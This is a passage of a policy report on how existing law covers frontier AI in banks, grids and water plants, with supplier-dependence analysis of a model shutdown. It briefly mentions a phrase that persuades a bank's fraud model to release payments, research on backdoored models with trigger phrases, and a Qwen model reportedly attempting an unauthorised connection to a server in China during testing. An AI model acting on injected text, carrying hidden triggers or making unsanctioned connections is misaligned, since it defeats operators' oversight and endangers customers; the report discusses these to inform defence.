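As with the bank's fraud agent, a person's review helps only if there is time for it. If an overloaded line can safely carry the extra power for 15 minutes and a controller needs four minutes to check each recommendation, the controller can handle one overload. But if a storm overloads six lines at once, the checks take 24 minutes, and the controller will have to approve some recommendations without reading them, just when mistakes are most likely to matter. The EU requires companies to assign competent people to oversight, but this doesn't solve the problem unless companies also assign enough people.

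Once the system operates breakers itself, its failure can directly endanger people, so it meets the amended definition. The company can't avoid this by buying the forecaster, the planner and the switching agent as three products. The law firm Freshfields reports that under the draft guidelines, a company must assess such an arrangement as a whole, including agents that coordinate their actions. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each operation, but someone must be able to step in and stop the system.

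American grids already use automatic switching. One kind, known in NERC's standards as a remedial action scheme, detects predetermined conditions and takes corrective action, such as disconnecting a generator when a particular line fails. The operator has to submit a new scheme for outside review before using it. An AI agent that follows a fixed list of conditions would probably need that review. An agent that judges for itself what looks dangerous needs the review more, but it might fall outside the definition because its conditions are not predetermined. NERC could fix this by extending the definition to any system that switches without a person's approval.

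The OCC's tiers for banks would separate these three uses more finely, by consequence and autonomy. A system either falls within the EU's category or it doesn't, so the same legal duties apply to an AI that recommends switching operations and one that carries them out. In practice, the second will probably cost more to supervise, because the company has to be able to stop it in time.

### An agent that repairs a water plant's software

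Suppose a water plant uses an AI agent only to find and fix software flaws, but the agent can install its fixes on the controller that sets the chlorine dose. One fix secures the controller but also misplaces a decimal point, raising the target from 2 milligrams per litre to 20.

The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety category. The Commission's draft also excludes them, including decoy systems used to study attackers and tools that detect stolen data. Another excluded example is a tool that monitors a power grid's network for intruders and works independently of the systems that control physical operations.

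The repair agent does not work independently of those systems. Its failure could make people ill, so it appears to meet the second part of the amended definition, which contains no exception for cybersecurity. A recital helps a court interpret an article but can't override it. The plant's operator could argue that lawmakers left the recital in place when they changed the definition, and that the draft requires a direct safety role. The argument for including the agent seems stronger, but no court has decided the question. The final guidelines could remove most of the practical doubt by limiting the exclusion to tools that can't change control software.

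If the exclusion covers the agent, the plant has no duty under the Act's high-risk rules to supervise it, keep its logs or report its failures. The plant is still responsible for the quality of its water and, if NIS2 covers it, must manage cyber risks, including those from its own maintenance. A small plant that NIS2 doesn't cover has neither the Act's AI-specific duties nor NIS2's cyber-risk duties.

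A small American utility that serves 3,000 people has even fewer duties. The 2018 law doesn't require it to assess cyber risks, and no federal rule requires it to test the agent's fixes before installing them. Federal drinking-water standards limit chlorine to 4 milligrams per litre, but as an annual average. One day at 20 milligrams per litre would raise an average of 2 to only about 2.05, which is still within the limit. If CISA's help for local utilities under the June executive order includes frontier models, the help could put a powerful repair agent into the plants with the fewest people to check its work.

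NIST's planned profile might help, since Sheh and Stanley say it could cover agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own, with tested guardrails. Meanwhile, the plant can give the agent a copy of the control software to work on and have an engineer test each fix before installing it. It can also fit the chlorine pump with a physical limit that software can't change, so that neither a bad fix nor an attacker who takes over the agent can deliver a dangerous dose.

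## Dependence on a few model suppliers

A business can limit what its AI agent does, but if it rents the underlying model, it can't be sure the model will stay available. This is supplier risk, which banks have managed for decades when relying on payroll firms and data centres. Concentration risk, a separate problem, arises when many businesses rely on the same supplier, so that one failure affects them all at once.

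Suppose 20 banks use AI models for fraud checks, and each model is out of service for two days a year. If each bank has its own supplier, the banks have 40 days of disruption in total, usually one bank at a time. If they all share a supplier, the total is still 40 days, but fraudsters would soon notice that all 20 banks lose their checks on the same two days.

When many firms rely on the same model, its mistakes could do more harm than its outages. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board warned that institutions using similar models would have correlated exposures (ESRB, 2025). For example, a fraudster who finds a phrase that persuades one bank's model to release a payment could try it at other banks that use the same model. The advisers also noted that the cost of building a large model keeps new suppliers out, and that a firm may find it expensive to switch when its supplier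 gets into trouble.

A bank can arrange a backup model, but it doesn't know which backup the other banks have chosen. If 20 banks used the same main supplier and the same backup, an outage at the first would send them all to the second, which might not have enough capacity. Only an authority that knew every bank's main and backup suppliers could identify this risk in advance.

EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. The summary doesn't show how many involved AI models, so the figures apply only to technology suppliers in general.

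### Why a hosted model strains the usual duties

When a bank uses a hosted model, the model runs on servers that the bank doesn't control. Supervisors expect the bank to manage it like any other service it buys, by checking the supplier's finances and security before signing, negotiating a contract that protects the bank, monitoring the service and planning how to leave. US banking agencies set out these steps in guidance they issued in 2023, and DORA makes them law in the EU.

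Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists the terms that EU financial firms must impose on technology suppliers. The terms cover incident notices, disaster recovery, the return of data, termination, audits, subcontractors and cooperation with regulators. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also take part in security tests that imitate real attackers, and the firm needs an exit plan.

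Some firms don't meet these requirements even for ordinary suppliers. Malta's financial regulator found that some had included only part of the required terms and that a few arrangements had no formal contract, according to The Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026).

A hosted model makes each step harder, starting with monitoring, because the supplier can change the model after a bank has tested it. National Law Review reports that the OCC's November framework for examiners covers changes to AI functions and notice of AI incidents, and warns that suppliers may modify a model without a matching change to the contract. A clause requiring notice of model changes helps only if it gives the bank time to repeat its tests. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version, which solves the problem until the developer retires that version.

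Audit rights are also less useful than they look. An auditor can inspect who has access to the developer's servers, but even the developer can't fully explain why its model released a particular payment. A developer with thousands of business customers also won't want each of them to send inspectors. DORA sensibly allows banks to pool their audits, which reduces the number of inspections but doesn't make the model's decisions easier to explain.

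Switching suppliers is the hardest step to plan. A bank that rents a customer database can copy its records to another supplier's database, and searches will return the same results. It can also move its prompts (the written instructions it gives a model), but another model may follow them differently. If the bank has fine-tuned a closed model, it can take its training examples with it, but the tuned version usually stays with the developer.

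### Direct oversight in the EU and the UK

DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. To choose these suppliers, the ESAs start with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assess how much damage a failure would do, how far important firms depend on the supplier for critical functions, and how easily those firms could replace it. The supplier can object before the decision becomes final.

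One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an information request or inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day. The overseer can't impose this penalty for rejecting a recommendation, but national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service as a last resort.

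These powers may be weaker against American companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", usually after a recommendation from a financial regulator. The Treasury can designate a supplier only if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes a process in which the supplier has three months to make its case and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide.

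The Bank of England, its banking supervisor and the FCA then oversee the supplier jointly. They can gather information, assess the supplier's resilience and make rules for it, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that they can require the supplier to test itself against severe scenarios, report incidents in stages and pay for outside expert reviews. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

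Neither regime has yet designated a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The ESAs named 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft. The UK Treasury designated those three and Oracle in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Google and Microsoft also develop models, but UK oversight covers only the services that are critical to finance. A model that Google sells through its cloud would be covered only if it became part of such a service.

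In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the July designations but said the government might one day need to consider specific AI firms (HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026).

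A model can become unavailable while the cloud host's servers keep working, as happened in June, so overseeing the host doesn't solve the problem. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that authorities may reach other suppliers by examining how designated companies manage their subcontractors. This could work if a bank buys Claude through AWS. But if the bank buys it directly from Anthropic, which rents servers from AWS, AWS is the subcontractor, and checks on AWS's subcontractors won't reach Anthropic.

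The ESAs have nevertheless asked designated suppliers how they are managing the new risks from AI, and expect to test this in their 2027 examinations, according to *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026).

Designating Anthropic could have made the company rehearse the withdrawal of a model and tell regulators which financial services depended on it, but it would not have let a British or European regulator cancel an American export order. The Treasury has a fair reason to wait, since it wants to designate only a few suppliers and a bank can usually replace a model faster than it can replace a cloud provider. But six months is a long time if many banks move their fraud checks to one model in the meantime.

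Authorities also need to know which firms depend on which suppliers. ESRB staff noted in July that DORA's registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and that some firms don't have to keep a register. New UK rules on reporting incidents and suppliers start on 18 March 2027, and HSF Kramer expects them to help regulators identify candidates for designation.

### Losing Fable 5 for 18 days

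The loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US export controls in June is the best test so far of a bank's exit plan. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Suppose the $60 billion bank's fraud agent had been handling 2,000 alerts a day on Fable 5.

People using Anthropic's apps could start new sessions on their default model or the older Opus 4.8. But requests sent to Fable 5 by customers' software failed, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The bank's agent would have stopped unless the bank had already programmed it to switch models.

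Opus 4.8 would have been enough as a second model, because Anthropic's other models kept working. It would not have helped if all of Anthropic's services had failed, so the best backup depends on what goes wrong.

| Backup | One model withdrawn, as in June | Developer's whole service fails | US restricts foreign access to several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Works | Fails | Could fail for foreign staff and subsidiaries |
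| Another US developer's model | Works | Works, unless both use the same failed cloud | Could fail for foreign staff and subsidiaries |
| Open-weight model on the bank's servers | Works | Works | Works if already installed |
| Simple rules and staff | Works, with less capacity | Works, with less capacity | Works, with less capacity |

The bank should test its prompt on the backup model, using past alerts whose outcomes it knows. If Fable 5 holds 10% of payments and the backup, given the same prompt, holds 20%, switching without this test would delay 200 more payments a day. Staff could rewrite the prompt in advance and repeat the test whenever either model changed.

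Sending the backup a little real work also helps a business notice when passwords or connections stop working. The extra output is cheap. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*. If the agent handles 2,000 alerts a day and each needs 2,000 output tokens, its output costs $200 a day, and sending an extra 5% of alerts to a backup at the same price adds $10. The time staff spend on testing would cost far more.

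**Manual capacity.** Four analysts who each work seven hours a day and spend five minutes on each alert can review 336 of the 2,000 daily alerts. If the rest waited, the backlog would reach almost 30,000 after 18 days. The bank would do better to prepare simple rules that release small payments to accounts the customer has paid before. If the rules cleared 1,600 alerts a day, five people could review the remaining 400, so the bank would need to borrow only one trained employee from another team.

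The rules would let some fraud through. If one in 400 of those small payments were fraudulent and the average loss were $500, the bank would lose $2,000 a day, or $36,000 over the whole shutdown. That loss is tolerable because the alternative is freezing 1,600 payments a day.

If the bank's euro-area lender hired a contractor's staff instead, that would probably not count as a technology service, so the European Banking Authority's September guidelines would apply rather than DORA. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* reports that the guidelines, like DORA, require an exit strategy when a supplier supports a critical function.

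No contract could have obliged Anthropic to defy the government or to give more notice than it had received. The bank could still have asked for continued access to an older model, help with switching and a prompt explanation of the cause. A refund would have been worth little, since 18 days of output at $200 a day cost $3,600. Anthropic offered a partial refund to customers who had upgraded after 9 June and cancelled before 20 June, according to Happy Mag.

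Some evidence suggests that the shutdown disrupted businesses, but nobody appears to have measured the losses. NDTV reported that thousands of businesses lost access and quoted a software executive who warned that whole business processes could stop, but it gave no figures. A British minister said the pause had affected customers in the UK as well as the US. Legion, a legal technology company that sued the government, made a more specific claim, alleging that losing access had significantly affected its business, according to Mondaq (2026). The ESRB wrote that the shutdown had effectively halted Project Glasswing.

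No bank is known to have reported a failure of its fraud checks. This isn't very reassuring, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and a careful bank would still have been testing it. Banks would have found it much harder to lose a model they had used for a year.

### Europe's strategic dependency

The June episode was also a warning to European banks about depending on another country. According to the ESRB, all the leading AI providers that the EU's financial sector uses, except France's Mistral, have their headquarters outside the EU. It fears that another government could use access to models as leverage, much as governments already restrict advanced chips and rare earth minerals.

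The AI Act regulates the models that foreign developers supply in the EU, but it can't make them supply any. The ESRB's warning *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) therefore called for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate access to new models. It also argued that giving access only to certain institutions or countries would fragment the EU's single financial market. If a large French bank can scan its software with the newest model and a small Slovenian one can't, attackers will prefer the Slovenian bank.

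The June shutdown supports part of this argument, because it showed that Washington can cut off a model within hours. But it also affected American customers, it lasted less than three weeks, and the stated reason was national security. It is therefore good evidence that access is fragile, but weak evidence that the United States would cut off access to put pressure on European banks. American developers also want European revenue, which gives them a reason to lobby against long restrictions.

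The UK has the same dependency. According to am.ee, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the shutdown by raising the issue of technological sovereignty and citing a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Chips alone would not have replaced Fable 5, but they would let British companies run a model whose weights they already had.

### Chinese models and open-weight backups

A bank that wants to depend less on American developers will find Chinese companies among the alternatives. The ESRB names DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba among the leading developers, and US bank supervisors have been asking banks whether they use Chinese models.

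The risk of using a Chinese model depends partly on where it runs. If a bank sends customers' payment records to a service in China, Chinese authorities might be able to obtain them. If the bank downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on an isolated server, the records stay in the bank, but the model could still contain hidden behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic have trained models that act normally until a trigger phrase appears in their input, and later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This doesn't show that any Chinese developer has done the same, but a bank would struggle to rule it out.

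A bank may also use a Chinese model without knowing it. If a software company builds a document tool on Alibaba's Qwen and sells it under an American brand, the bank will find out only by asking. The bank should ask all its software suppliers whether their products use Chinese models before an examiner does.

The great advantage of an open-weight model as a backup is that nobody can switch off a copy the bank already has. But the bank takes over work a developer would otherwise do, including security, updates and maintaining safeguards. It also has to pay for computers that may sit idle. Eight rented chips at $3 an hour each cost about $210,000 a year, nearly three times the $73,000 that the fraud agent's output costs on Fable 5. The bank could rent chips only in an emergency, but after a large outage many other companies would want them too.

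Open weights also help attackers. A fraudster can download the same model and try millions of payment messages against it, without triggering the bank's alarms, until one gets through. If many banks chose the same open model as their backup, they would no longer depend on a shared supplier, but a message that fooled one bank's model could also fool the others. Simple rules and trained staff look like a better first backup for a fraud agent, with an open model added if the bank has the resources to test it properly.

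### Insurance and liability when a model fails

A bank that loses money through a model's mistake may recover very little from the developer. An American Banker opinion article says suppliers' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Suppose a bank pays $73,000 a year in fees and its fraud agent wrongly releases a $5 million transfer. Even if the bank proved that the developer broke the contract, it would recover at most 1.5% of its loss. Proving a breach would also be hard if the contract warned that the model's answers might be wrong.

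Developers have a reasonable argument for a cap on their liability, because the bank decides whether its agent can release $1,000 or $5 million, and the developer can't price a risk it neither sees nor controls. The argument is much weaker when the developer causes the failure, for example by changing the model without the promised notice. A large bank could negotiate a higher cap for those cases. According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework addresses who is responsible under the contract for model errors and harm to customers, so an examiner may ask what the bank agreed to.

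A business's liability insurance may not cover claims involving generative AI. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies by using optional clauses from Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, according to American Banker. The article doesn't report how many insurers have adopted the clauses or refused a claim because of them.

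The exclusion probably has a limited effect on a bank, because general liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel, and would rarely have paid for a mistaken transfer anyway. It matters more to a retailer whose chatbot falsely accuses a competitor of fraud. The bank has more reason to check whether its crime, cyber and professional liability policies each cover a payment that its own agent released when no one had broken into its systems.

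It should also ask about outages. Some cyber policies pay for business lost when a supplier's systems fail, but they often exclude losses from government orders. Under such a policy, a bank might have a claim if its fraud agent stopped working because of a crash at Anthropic, but it would probably have to bear the cost itself if the Commerce Department's letter was the cause.

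## Whether existing rules are enough

Authorities have mostly responded to frontier models by applying existing rules. The case for doing so rests on four assumptions: duties about outcomes cover any technology, supervisors can see what firms do, the firm with the duty can control the risk, and authorities can act before serious harm occurs. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the rules have a gap in scope, evidence, control or timing, respectively. Each type of gap needs a different remedy. For example, extending a duty to more companies doesn't help a supervisor who can't see what those companies are doing.

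### Scope: do duties about outcomes cover any technology?

A building society's duty to restore its services applies whatever caused the failure, so lawmakers don't have to predict new threats. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defended this approach in December, after two OpenAI models completed the hardest attack simulation the UK's AI Security Institute had built. He said that the tools, standards and frameworks needed against AI-powered attacks already exist and that only the urgency is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC's annual report supports his view, since 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and misused accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already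 had'*.

But existing duties cover only some companies. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors. A strict resilience rule for banks does not cover a furniture retailer, and the federal duty to assess cyber risks does not cover the smallest water utilities.

Negligence and consumer law cover every company, but a court usually decides what reasonable care required only after someone has suffered a loss, and a small company may be unable to pay for that loss. The argument for relying on existing rules therefore holds for banks but not for much of the rest of the economy. Legislators can close this kind of gap more easily than the others because they can extend a duty that already works elsewhere.

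### Evidence: can supervisors see what firms do?

Bank supervisors have unusually good access to information because examiners can ask for a bank's records. Outside finance, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. It had to help with 337, of which 80 were nationally significant.

An examiner still can't see anything that is hidden from the bank. In a letter of 17 November, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators wrote that major US banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. The banks sometimes could not tell whether an agent was working for the customer or for someone else. Their login records may look the same in both cases if the agent uses the customer's password.

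Governments can also lack information about frontier models. The UK institute has relied on developers for early access, and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In other cases, governments have information that the businesses at risk lack. On 2 December three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but did not say which cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies' statement gave financial firms no timelines or technical requirements.

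A firm can often act without the missing facts. The $60 billion bank can move to post-quantum cryptography without knowing which older method is weak, but it has to decide where to start. Suppose it has 400 systems, 60 of which use the weak method, and can convert ten a month. If it knew which 60, it could convert them all in six months, but if it chose at random, it would reach only about nine of them in that time. The agencies could reduce this gap by telling operators in confidence which method is weak. Identifying customers' agents needs a technical fix, such as giving each agent its own login with its own limits.

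### Control: can the firm that has the duty manage the risk?

The best argument for holding the deployer responsible is that the deployer decides what its agent may do. Developers use the same argument for capping their own liability.

Other risks begin with a supplier. A bank can't write a patch for software it doesn't own or stop a developer from retiring a model. As another example, the senators cited a report by researchers at Cohere, an AI company, that a Chinese-developed Qwen model had tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during a security test. The finding did not establish deliberate malice. A business that bought a product containing Qwen would have had no say in how Alibaba trained the model.

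But the business could have blocked the connection with a firewall that lets the model's server contact only approved addresses. This works whatever causes the model to attempt a connection. Haigh similarly advises cutting off internet access for systems that don't need it, and taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them.

This reply is strong for an isolated drafting tool but weaker for a hospital's only patient-records system, because staff need it every hour. It also assumes that the firm has engineers to build the barriers. Where only the supplier can remove a risk, a duty on the customer mostly determines who pays afterwards. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will partly address this problem once it fully applies to manufacturers.

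### Timing: can authorities act before serious harm?

Authorities can apply duties already in force without waiting the years that a new law can take. Two UK ministers warned business leaders about the new models in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Within six weeks, the UK's financial authorities had explained how their existing rules applied.

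Officials can request changes to companies' systems faster than companies can make them. Haigh wants organisations to find and deal with vulnerabilities within hours, while the senators wrote that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. A regulator could quickly turn Haigh's deadline into a rule, but companies would still need the engineers to meet it. The threat may also change before the work is finished. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

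Supporters of the present approach can point out that the US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, and that familiar precautions still stop many attacks. But the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Publicity may explain some of that increase, because victims who have just read about AI attacks are more likely to suspect one. It is a less plausible explanation for an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions.

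### Measuring the timing gap

US banking agencies left generative AI out of their model guidance on 17 April 2026, and the OCC published its framework for examiners about six and a half months later, on 4 November. The June executive order led to a finished framework faster, in about two months.

The AI Security Institute measures a model's cyber capability by the length of the tasks it can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The institute's latest published estimate, made in February, is that this length doubles every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, 6.6 months allows 1.4 doublings, or growth of about 2.6 times. If a frontier model could handle a one-hour task in April, its successor in November could handle one of about 2 hours 40 minutes.

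Other estimates differ somewhat. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using a 50% success rate. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* gave the UK institute's figure as four months.

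| Doubling time | Growth over 201 days | Growth over two months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AI Security Institute, November 2025) | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4.7 months (AI Security Institute, February 2026) | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months (as techUK reported) | 3.1 times | 1.4 times |

The estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving any single model out of the institute's February calculation gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 2.5 to 3.1 times over the 201 days. A larger problem is that the institute has run out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in its main set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute also limits how much text a model can process on each task, so its results understate what the model could do with a higher limit.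 Since models released after February beat the earlier trend, the estimate of 2.6 times is more likely to be too low than too high.

A smooth curve also hides sudden jumps in capability. The AI Security Institute's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June and announced Astra's cyber capability in September. The formula gives growth of about 40% between those dates, but the success rate on this test rose from zero to 100%.

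A model that can complete longer tasks will not necessarily cause more harm. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Defenders have these models too, so a bank that uses one to close its easiest entry points may be safer in November than it was in April, even though attackers have improved.

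Existing law applied during both intervals. The $60 billion bank had a duty to operate safely throughout the 201 days, and the framework that ended the wait added no requirement. Finishing quickly didn't guarantee a useful framework either, since the White House completed its own in two months and then kept it secret.

Tests can also fall behind AI capability while they are being built. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time the institute used it. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, it would have more than doubled while the institute was building the test.

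### Putting the Accord into law

Congress could make the White House Accord's internal controls and outside audits mandatory. This would mainly narrow the evidence gap, because a law could require developers to send audit reports to a regulator and could cover companies that never signed the accord. Anthropic's chief executive supports mandatory audits, while the Cato Institute prefers self-policing.

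Companies that support regulation in general may still oppose specific rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and asking for more government investment. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, the advocacy group Public Citizen accused them of hypocrisy, saying they were also fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Public investment costs the companies nothing, so their response to a binding audit bill would be better evidence of what they want than the letter.

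Audits would take a larger share of revenue from small developers than from large ones. If an audit cost $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of that on the audit, while one with $100 million would spend 10%. A revenue threshold of $500 million, like California's, would limit the share to 2%, but it would exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

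### A statutory power to block a release

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, and Anthropic would accept a power to block models if it were based on a statute. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics fears that gatekeeping would favour established developers. The EU already has a similar power for urgent cases.

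Open-weight models provide the best argument for acting before release. The AI Security Institute points out that once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 three days after launching it, but could not have done so if customers had downloaded the model. An American power to block releases would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own weights. Lyptus Research found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so even if the power were used well, it would protect defenders for only months.

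A mistaken block also hurts defenders. If 1,000 hospitals would each have used a new model to fix 20 serious flaws in its first month, a wrongful 30-day block would leave 20,000 flaws open for an extra month. Congress could limit the damage by having each order expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. The developer would also see the government's evidence, which Anthropic says it received only verbally in June.

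### Mandatory testing or licensing

A testing law would require developers to let an outside body examine a model, while a licensing law would also forbid release until that body approved it. NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights regretted that the June order ruled out a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in the UK. The Trump administration has avoided large-scale AI regulation because it fears falling behind China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

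The delay from reviews need not do much harm. If every review took 30 days, customers would always be a month behind. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, their newest model would be about 14% less capable than it would have been without reviews. That seems acceptable if reviews catch a model that could break into hospitals, provided reviewers keep to the 30 days.

Keeping the tests difficult would cost more. If a law had used Zero Energy to separate safe models from dangerous ones in June, legislators would have needed a harder test by December to tell one dangerous model from another. Licensing also turns every dispute over a test into a dispute over whether a company can sell its product. Mandatory testing without licensing looks like the better first step, because it would end the UK institute's reliance on developers' goodwill without requiring officials to approve every release.

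### Incident reporting by deployers

If a retailer's AI agent sends 50,000 customers' addresses to the wrong company, the retailer may have to report a data breach. But privacy law doesn't necessarily require it to record that an agent made the decision, or which model the agent used. If five other retailers have the same problem with the same model, each may treat it as a private matter.

Requiring deployers to report serious AI incidents would reveal such patterns. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would partly do this by requiring more companies to report serious attacks, with tougher penalties for those that don't. It would probably not cover a mistake by a retailer's AI agent, because that isn't an attack.

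The public cost looks modest. If a wider duty produced ten times as many reports as the NCSC now receives, and each took two hours to sort, sorting them would take about 22 full-time staff. Companies would bear more of the burden. A bank that operates in several countries may have to file different forms while its engineers are still removing an intruder, so it has good reason to oppose another deadline. Authorities could win over some of these companies by accepting one short form at first and the details later.

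### Rules that update automatically

Only a vote of the legislature can change California's threshold for frontier models. Capability, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, grows nearly sixfold in a year. A law could instead tie a duty to a published measure, so that the duty would change with the measure and not need another vote.

Shortening legal deadlines automatically as AI improves could cause problems. If the US grid's 70-day limit for dealing with patches shrank in proportion to the growth of AI capability, it would fall to about 12 days after one year and two days after two years. Engineers who work on live power equipment can't double their speed every few months, so many operators would break the rule or install untested patches. Automatic changes would also make it harder for companies to plan, and any error in measuring AI capability would carry over into the law.

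It would be safer to trigger the review automatically and leave the decision to people. For example, a law could require a regulator to reconsider its patching deadlines within 60 days whenever a public institute finds that a model can complete a new class of attack. The regulator could still decide to keep the old deadlines. It would need permanent technical staff.

### Prospects in the United States, the UK and the EU

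Bills that the current US Congress has not passed will lapse when a new one meets in January 2027, so sponsors of measures such as the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and President Trump can veto what passes. His administration wants one federal standard in place of state laws, so a bargain might be possible in which Congress requires audits and overrides those laws.

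Businesses have reason to look closely at the details of any such bargain. Customers could end up with less protection if Congress copied the Accord's vague promise of "robust" controls and cancelled California's rule that developers must follow their own published frameworks. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI models* notes that Connecticut passed whistleblower protections for frontier models in May. If Congress cancelled those too, customers might lose evidence from developers' employees, who may reveal problems that an auditor's sample misses.

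The senators suggested an easier route in their November letter. They asked the administration's task force to bring together developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies. They also wanted NIST to develop guidance and standards for defensive AI tools, and CISA to help banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses adopt the tools. Much of this could begin without a new statute, and developers would have little reason to oppose it. It would help with control and timing but would not require any developer to show its evidence.

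In the UK, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has made AI a priority for the country's G20 presidency in 2027, after the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him on 29 November. He wants other countries to join a "Manchester Compact", under which people would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage risks. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that he hopes to have major safeguards before the summit in November 2027, but calls that timetable doubtful. An agreement among countries with such different interests will probably be general. The cybersecurity bill would do more for British businesses, and sooner, because Parliament can pass it without other countries' agreement.

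The EU needs new powers less than the other two do, because the AI Act already gives the Commission strong ones. The EU's recent changes to the Act have mostly given companies more time. Regulation alone can't meet the European Systemic Risk Board's call for access to new models.

### Lawsuits to halt frontier development

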